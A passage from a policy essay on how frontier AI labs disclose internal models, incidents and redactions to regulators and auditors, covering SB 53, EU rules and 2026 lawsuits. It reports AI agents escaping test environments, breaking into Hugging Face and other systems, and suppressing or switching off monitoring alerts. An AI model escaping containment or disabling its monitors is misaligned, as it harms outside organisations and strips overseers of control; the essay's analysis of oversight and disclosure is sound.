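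The ban on false statements would still have applied. If Anthropic had quietly decided never to pause but kept advertising the old policy, it would have misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contained the promise. Abandoning the promise openly was lawful. Even if the promise had been in the statutory framework, Anthropic could have dropped it and told the public up to 30 days later.

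## Reporting unreleased models and incidents to regulators

California requires a lab to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, so a lab that keeps its best model for its own staff never has to publish one about it. Release is a convenient trigger because everyone can see when it happens, but some of the worst risks begin before then.

A model can speed up AI research while only the lab's staff have access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its staff became about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. If a model used in this way is misaligned, it could leave security holes in the lab's code, as well as posing the risks to safety research and later models that Anthropic described in its prospectus. A thief who copies the weights gets the same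 abilities even if the lab never sold the model. An experimental model can also harm people outside the lab. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### What researchers want labs to report

Charnock and colleagues drew up 15 questions that a lab should answer about the models it uses internally. The questions also cover models sold to the public if the lab uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its core systems. Internal deployment usually means use before or without release, so this scope is broader than usual. The broader scope is sensible because a public model that can edit the lab's training code may be more dangerous than an unreleased one that drafts emails.

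| Subject | What the lab would disclose (an asterisk marks the four priorities) |
|---|---|
| Abilities | How its internal models are related to its released ones; their scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; their share of the computing that the lab spends on running models internally; broadly, how their abilities differ from those of public models* |
| Use | Which tasks they do; whether they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how* |
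| Safeguards | Which safeguards are in place*; how the lab has tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor them |
| Governance | Which uses it prohibits; its rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviour it monitors and how it would respond*; how it reviews its practices; roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are |

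The lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. A fixed schedule helps because labs retrain and adapt these models continuously, so no launch date can trigger a report.

The question about human review is probably the most revealing. If a lab makes 10,000 changes to its training process in a quarter and experts review 40% of them, no expert has reviewed the other 6,000. A lab could raise that percentage by having engineers approve changes they haven't read, which is why the question also covers the method of review.

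The question about how internal models differ from public ones works less well for a lab like SSI, which has no public model. SSI would have to describe its model's abilities without a comparison, or compare them with those of another company's model.

Labs have reasonable objections to publishing some items on the list. If a lab reported a sudden rise in its internal computing use, competitors could infer that something had worked and feel pressure to race. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or the model itself, get around it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that labs publish a short summary and give the details to regulators or independent evaluators in confidence. This seems workable, since labs already publish some of this information. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had stress-tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely.

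The paper also raises the problem that a lab that must report what it finds has a reason not to look very hard, even if its reports are kept confidential. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring particular tests, so that a lab couldn't avoid bad results by never running them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had treated internal use more as a national security issue. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argued that labs' security was probably too weak to keep out foreign governments. They wanted labs to borrow stricter practices from nuclear and biological research, and to work with government and universities to develop new ones for AI. They also proposed that the American government evaluate more internal systems and give labs intelligence about who was trying to attack them. Charnock and colleagues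 also cite the report to support regular reporting and independent evaluation.

The paper summarises a later proposal by Delaney and others to tie reports to the lab's safety case, its written argument that using the model is safe enough. The lab would have to report again whenever a change made that argument invalid, and in more depth when the model had become much more capable. If the risks had hardly changed, the lab could mostly confirm its previous report. This saves work, but it lets the lab decide whether its own argument still holds, so the 90-day limit is a useful backstop.

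### Who receives the confidential reports

Several laws already require labs to tell officials about internal models or serious incidents. The public sees very little of what they report.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | Nothing |
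| California, incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised totals, once a year |
| New York, risks from internal use | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months | Nothing |
| New York, incidents | The same office | 72 hours | Whatever the office includes in its annual report |
| EU, report on each model | AI Office | When the model goes on the EU market | At most a summary |
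| EU, serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Nothing routinely |

In California, only large frontier developers have to send the summaries on internal use. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and the 15 questions are meant to fill that gap. New York requires similar summaries from January 2027.

The duty to report incidents covers every developer of a frontier model, including one with no revenue. The California Legislature listed four kinds of "critical safety incident":

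- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

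Under this law, a lab would not have to report that foreign spies had stolen the weights of even the most dangerous model if nobody had been hurt yet. The Act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also counts damage to property. Only the item on deception lets officials learn of a problem before anyone is harmed, and the lab must first judge how much the behaviour adds to the risk of catastrophe.

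When a listed incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act's fines apply only to large developers, so even a lab as well funded as SSI could ignore the deadline with little legal consequence if it had no sales.

California's Legislature exempted all of these reports from the state's public-records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Officials may share them with legislators, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information. Since only a few companies have trained models of this size, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep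 them anonymous.

Singer and colleagues concluded in their Carnegie report that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who contributed to the report, has since joined the emergency office.

The European rules cover stolen weights better. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates until it resolves the incident. It must also file a separate report on each model, which describes how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But it owes that report only when it puts the model on the EU market, so this requirement, too, depends on the model's release.

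### The 2026 incidents as a disclosure timeline

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days in July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it did not realise it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment.

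OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, including break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations.

The state found that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the intruders had opened five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The emergency office's first annual report may therefore leave out the year's best-known AI incident.

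On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was injured, but not an agent that attacked only its own developer's systems, which had also happened at OpenAI.

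On 26 August OpenAI published a report acknowledging that its experimental models had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure. By then the public had known about the hack for five weeks. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A day before Bonta's announcement, reports appeared that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

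In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which looks closer to SB 53's item on deception. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether the agents deceived the company and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe. The public has no right to see any report OpenAI filed, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab reported in confidence or decided it didn't have to.

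The timeline also shows a weakness in deadlines that run from discovery, which give a lab with poor monitoring more time than a careful one. A lab that never notices an incident never has to report it. Even if SB 53 had covered the hack, OpenAI's 15 days would have started only when it found out, which by its own account was after Hugging Face called. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could alert the state itself if it knew which lab's model was responsible.

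### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites two laws other than SB 53, neither of which requires 50 casualties. The Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public authorities to stop a public nuisance, something that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

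In its fraud claim, California alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments while removing safeguards from experimental models, breaking its internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its defences were too weak. In its nuisance claim, the state alleges that these tests endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. According to the state, the agents also got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

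The most important allegation for disclosure is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as Xinhua reported. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

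OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

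OpenAI has a point about being singled out, because Anthropic's and Meta's models also escaped. It has also published more than SB 53 required. But its statement doesn't explain the difference between 27 and 80. The larger number could include brief failures that never left OpenAI's own network, which a company might reasonably not announce individually. Outsiders can't judge without a list, and the state says it asked for roughly that and didn't get it.

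The OpenAI case suggests that Charnock and colleagues were too optimistic about omissions. They thought labs would have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a written record could later be used against them. But a published record of 27 incidents can give the wrong impression even if every detail is accurate, and it took a subpoena to reveal the larger number.

California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money and profits that OpenAI obtained improperly, and court orders to change how the company works. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe at most $400,000 in penalties (80 × $2,500 × 2). The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements, or the people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson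 under the state's consumer laws, counting individual marketing communications about its pelvic mesh implants as violations. The orders to change its testing would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties.

No court has yet ruled on any of these claims, but the suit already shows that a state can pursue a lab over an unreleased model without using an AI law. However, a state can't learn of incidents promptly this way. Bonta's office opened its formal investigation only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the incident.

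### Europe's inquiries and the research exemption

In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

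*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to people quoted by Bloomberg. The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to such a request, even if the company broke no other rule.

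The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether this exclusion prevents the Commission from acting.

The argument for the exemption is strong if one looks at each model separately. Legislators did not want researchers to need a regulator's approval for every experiment, and an experimental model that nobody can buy has not gone on the market. Under a recital in the Act, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

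However, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because it requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. If OpenAI later sold a version of the model that had escaped, it would be odd for the company's risk assessment to ignore the escape.

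The exclusion for research also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test anything on Hugging Face, which is true as far as anyone knows. But it would be strange for the exclusion to cover an accidental attack on an uninvolved company when it doesn't cover a planned test on a willing partner.

The Commission's reading would apply only to companies that sell models in Europe, because those models bring them under the Act. SSI has nothing on the market, so it would probably owe the AI Office no incident report however the dispute ends.

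### Three proposals in Congress

Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53's incident reports. Three major proposals from members of Congress could change this, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

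Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. This part of the bill would not apply to a lab that planned no release, the same gap as in California's transparency reports.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Reporting requirements for developers of unreleased models would probably depend on how widely the new regulator used its power to evaluate models.

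The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, depends least on whether a model has been released. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model before the lab had written any report about it. The government could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow, though it could hardly enforce such limits without regular measurements during development. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, and labs can train several generations of models in that time.

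## Deciding what to withhold and letting outsiders check it

Until Congress passes something like the SAFE AI Act, American labs largely decide for themselves what outsiders may see. They usually justify withholding information by saying that competitors would copy it, that thieves and attackers would exploit it, or that the knowledge itself is dangerous.

### Competition

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding information. Ilya Sutskever, then at the company, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

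The best case for this kind of secrecy is that nobody will pay for expensive research if rivals can read the results for free. Secrecy can also help safety, because a lab with a year's lead can delay a release for more tests, which it would be tempted to skip if its rivals were a week behind.

But secrecy may delay rivals for less time than a lab hopes. Sixteen months after OpenAI's report, Meta released Llama 3.1, a model roughly as good as GPT-4 that anyone could download. Researchers change employers, and rivals often arrive at the same idea on their own. Secrecy also makes a lab's claims harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI advertised GPT-4's results on school and professional exams, and outsiders had to rely on the company's own check for exam questions in the training data. Competition can justify hiding a method, but it is a poor reason to hide a safety result, because knowing that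 a model failed a test does little to help a rival.

### Security against theft and misuse

A lab has good reasons not to publish how it stores its weights, what sets off its monitoring, or which requests get past its safety filters. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the lab's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, and that there have probably been many more. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology.

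Ding worked at Google, though, so the company could not have stopped him by publishing less. Security specialists also distrust defences that work only while nobody knows about them. A lab that requires two people to approve every copy of the weights can say so without helping a thief much. If disclosing a defence would help a thief a lot, the defence is too weak. Secrecy also lets labs hide bad security. OpenAI's agents switched off monitoring in 2026, so outsiders have reason to want more than a lab's word that its monitoring works.

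### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. Conjecture, a London AI start-up, published a policy for handling such risks in July 2022. The policy sorted information into three levels: secret, for selected individuals; private, for a fixed group such as the whole company; and public. Conjecture feared that ideas for making AI more capable would speed up a race between labs. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already made secrecy the default for most of its new research.

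The argument for caution is that a lab can publish withheld research later but can't take back what it has published. However, outsiders can't criticize an idea that is kept secret, and researchers may overrate how dangerous or original their own ideas are. Conjecture was also a for-profit company, so whatever its motives, its policy protected ideas it might want to sell.

Anthropic and OpenAI made a stronger case for withholding in December 2026. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they disclosed that while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

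An attacker who knew the method might be able to exploit it long before everyone had replaced the affected systems. The labs said the weaknesses do not affect the available replacements, the government's post-quantum standards. These are encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers and based on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

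The objection is that withholding details leaves defenders guessing too. The labs named no algorithm, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that two government notices of 2 December seemed to disagree. In one, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, issued with two other agencies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. A bank's security chief knows from this what to install, but not how fast to do it or which old systems to replace first.

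Also, secrecy can only delay the problem. If two labs found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could too. The labs accept this, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Outsiders can't read what a lab withholds, but they can check whether it publishes similar findings when publication is harmless. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December, Anthropic withheld findings about cryptography that people rely on. Both sets of findings would have advertised its models equally well, so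 the difference in danger explains its choice better than a commercial motive does.

Knowing whom a lab has told also helps distinguish safety secrets from trade secrets. A lab will normally want some defenders to know a safety secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they went to the government, but it has no such reason to share a trade secret.

Safety reasons for withholding information also often expire. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing their methods. Their explanation would be more convincing if they promised to publish once most of the world had switched to the new standards.

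Finally, the reason has to apply to each item withheld. It applies to the labs' methods, but less well to the discovery dates, which would let outsiders check the claim that the labs reported the weaknesses "promptly". Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November, and investors might also like to know whether it had made the discoveries by then. There may be an innocent explanation, since a date could help a foreign lab work out how capable a model it needs, but the labs haven't given one.

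Labs often have both motives. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at the same time. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful features in that area. Such a limit reduces the risk of misuse and also signals to investors that the model is very powerful.

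A lab can state its reason for each omission so that people can judge the reasons separately, even though it can't prove that its motives are pure. California requires something similar.

### Redacting a document under SB 53

The California Legislature lets a developer redact the safety framework and transparency reports that SB 53 makes it publish, but only where this is necessary for one of five purposes:

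- to protect its trade secrets;
- to protect its cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

The permitted grounds for redaction do not include embarrassment or commercial sensitivity, though a developer may redact trade secrets. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not need advance approval for a redaction.

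A careful lab could work in this order:

1. Write and date the full version first, and store it.
2. Underline each conclusion and list the facts it depends on.
3. Match each sensitive phrase to one of the five purposes. If none applies, leave the phrase in.
4. Cut as few words as possible, and label each cut with what it contained and why it went.
5. Give the result to someone who hasn't read the full version, and ask whether the conclusions still follow.

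Suppose an imaginary lab's risk report contains this paragraph, in which the brackets stand for details that the full version spells out:

> We asked the model 120 questions about producing [a named pathogen], once each. With its safeguards off, it answered 78 correctly, while a panel of virologists averaged 66. It helped most with [a named production step]. With its safeguards on, it answered three questions and refused the rest. It answered those three because of [a trick in the wording], and we have not yet fixed this. We had trained it to refuse using [a new method]. Our framework allows release if the model answers fewer than 5% of such questions with its safeguards on. It answered 2.5%, so we released it.

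| Detail | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The pathogen and the production step | Redact | Public safety, because they show an attacker where the model is most useful |
| The trick in the wording | Redact | Public safety |
| The new training method | Redact if the lab really keeps it secret | Trade secret |
| 120 questions, once each | Keep | Readers need it to judge how thorough the test was |
| 78 correct answers against 66 | Keep | It shows how dangerous the model is if the safeguards fail |
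| Three answers, one unfixed cause | Keep | It is embarrassing, but of little use to anyone who doesn't know the trick |
| The 5% limit | Keep | Without it, nobody can check the decision |

The lab might label the trick "Redacted: a way around our safeguards. Reason: public safety." Readers would learn almost nothing from a label such as "sensitive information."

The lab would probably most like to leave out the words "once each". If every attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.975^100). Someone who knew the trick would probably need far fewer attempts. Including those two words lets a reader see that the lab met its own limit and that the limit is a bad one.

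One weakness in the law is that a large developer has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments. The lab could leave the unfixed trick out of the summary, and there would be no redaction to label. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because a lab that praised its safeguards while leaving out a known flaw in them would be taking a legal risk.

An outside reader can check real redactions in much the same way. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the full text of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or contribute to a catastrophe in other ways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the five passages Anthropic cut from the public version. METR asked what kind of information each passage contained, whether Anthropic's stated reason for cutting it was true, whether the cut balanced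 Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. To cut such a passage from a document that SB 53 requires, Anthropic would have to show that it was a trade secret. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better, although the company could have released part of one with little harm.

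### Checking a claim without publishing the evidence

Sometimes a lab can prove a result without revealing how it got there. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK is easy to verify because anyone with the code can watch it recover keys from a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. A lab that wanted to keep the code secret could let an outsider create new keys, hand over only the public halves, and see whether the lab can work out the private ones. This test would prove that the attack works but also reveal which scheme is broken, so only a few trusted people could safely run it for the December findings.

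The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack somewhat faster. A computer can check a formal proof of such a claim, but Green warns that human experts may still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

A lab can also prove that it had a document by a certain date without releasing it at the time. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, and publishes only that. When it releases the document years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has altered the text. The hash doesn't prove that the document is accurate.

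Most safety claims can't be tested that neatly, so somebody has to read the evidence and ask questions. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. One was about an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then treated the problem as minor and published the 4% figure. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought parts of the argument were weak. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do too much on its own was a small survey of its staff.

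### Four levels of audit

When an outside firm audits a lab, readers need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time | What the conclusion is worth | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Finds glaring faults, but largely takes the lab's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
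| 2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Months | Finds carelessness and cherry-picked tests, but can miss hidden training runs or clever fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Every model, its training data and any decision the auditor wants to examine, with constant monitoring | Several years | Very likely to be right; finds most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
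| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Should detect even a determined attempt to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year, the third in early 2027 at the earliest, and the fourth in late 2027 at the earliest. They recommended the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They called their cost estimates highly uncertain.

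They want auditors to work towards assessing the whole company, although a first-level audit covers a single system and reveals little about the others. An audit can correctly find that a lab's best-known product is safe while missing an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider access to the lab's computers. This matters most at a lab like SSI, where every model is internal. SSI could easily afford a $1 million audit, which would take about 0.01% of the roughly $8 billion it has reportedly raised.

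Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, such as METR, that evaluate AI models, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But they also list what an audit at each level would fail to detect, and people selling a service rarely disclose its limits.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised outside evaluators access close to that of an employee. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

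Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a six-member METR team employee-like access, along with company computers and office space. METR will publish its risk assessments. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

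OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, in training and when OpenAI's staff use the models.

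Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's internal tests and its safety-case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must approve each staff member, sees the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

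Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Sam Altman's 12 September pledge.

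On the four-level scale, Transluce's pilot is as long as a level-one audit and includes some of the documents of level two. Its most serious limit is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because a committee may learn that an unreleased model is dangerous while the public reads only about released ones.

However, Transluce can tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo negotiated a similar right. This discourages refusals. If OpenAI refused a request for the logs of a particular training run, for example, readers would know to ask about that run.

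### Auditors the lab chooses and pays

A lab that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

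AI labs could pay into a similar fund. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the lab only at the third level and above. At lower levels, they rely on auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait for a period before moving between a lab and an audit firm.

An auditor that takes no money from a lab can still depend on it in other ways. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and desks, but OpenAI controls its access, and Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a larger assessment. Anthropic's rules bar evaluators from owning its shares, but one evaluator, Accenture, is a consultancy that agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services built on it. Accenture may do honest work, yet it would lose business if customers came to distrust Anthropic's models.

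The lab can also influence when the public learns of a problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole if it has a time limit, but much less so for a finding that the lab broke its own rules, because no one can undo the breach.

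If a lab sells a model, researchers it did not choose can also test the model. But a researcher who tries to break the model's safeguards may violate the terms of use and lose their account. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours, which are legal protections for outsiders who test models in good faith. These protections wouldn't help outsiders check a lab that gives them nothing to test.

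### Employees as a check

Employees already have the access that auditors have to negotiate. SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to a newspaper.

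An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. If the employee wins, the court can order the lab to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter, except any director accused in a report.

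Unlike the Act's fines, the protection against retaliation doesn't depend on revenue. If a lab without sales fired a safety researcher for reporting a danger, the researcher could sue, provided the lab had trained a large enough model.

However, covered employees include only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the models and notices something alarming may not qualify, and a contractor probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, but it doesn't help if what the lab did was dangerous but legal.

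SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any reward for reporting to the SEC. Such rewards can be 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC doesn't have to show that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting.

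If a researcher at the imaginary lab heard the founder tell investors that the method always worked, when it had worked in one run out of five, the researcher could report this to the SEC even if their contract forbade it. Reporting to the SEC before complaining to a manager would be safer, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the main federal protection for securities whistleblowers covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

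OpenAI's agreements tested the rule. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. In July The Washington Post published details of a whistleblower complaint to the SEC. It alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The whistleblowers had wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement, but as far as is publicly known, it never brought a case. Press coverage had already led OpenAI to change its contracts.

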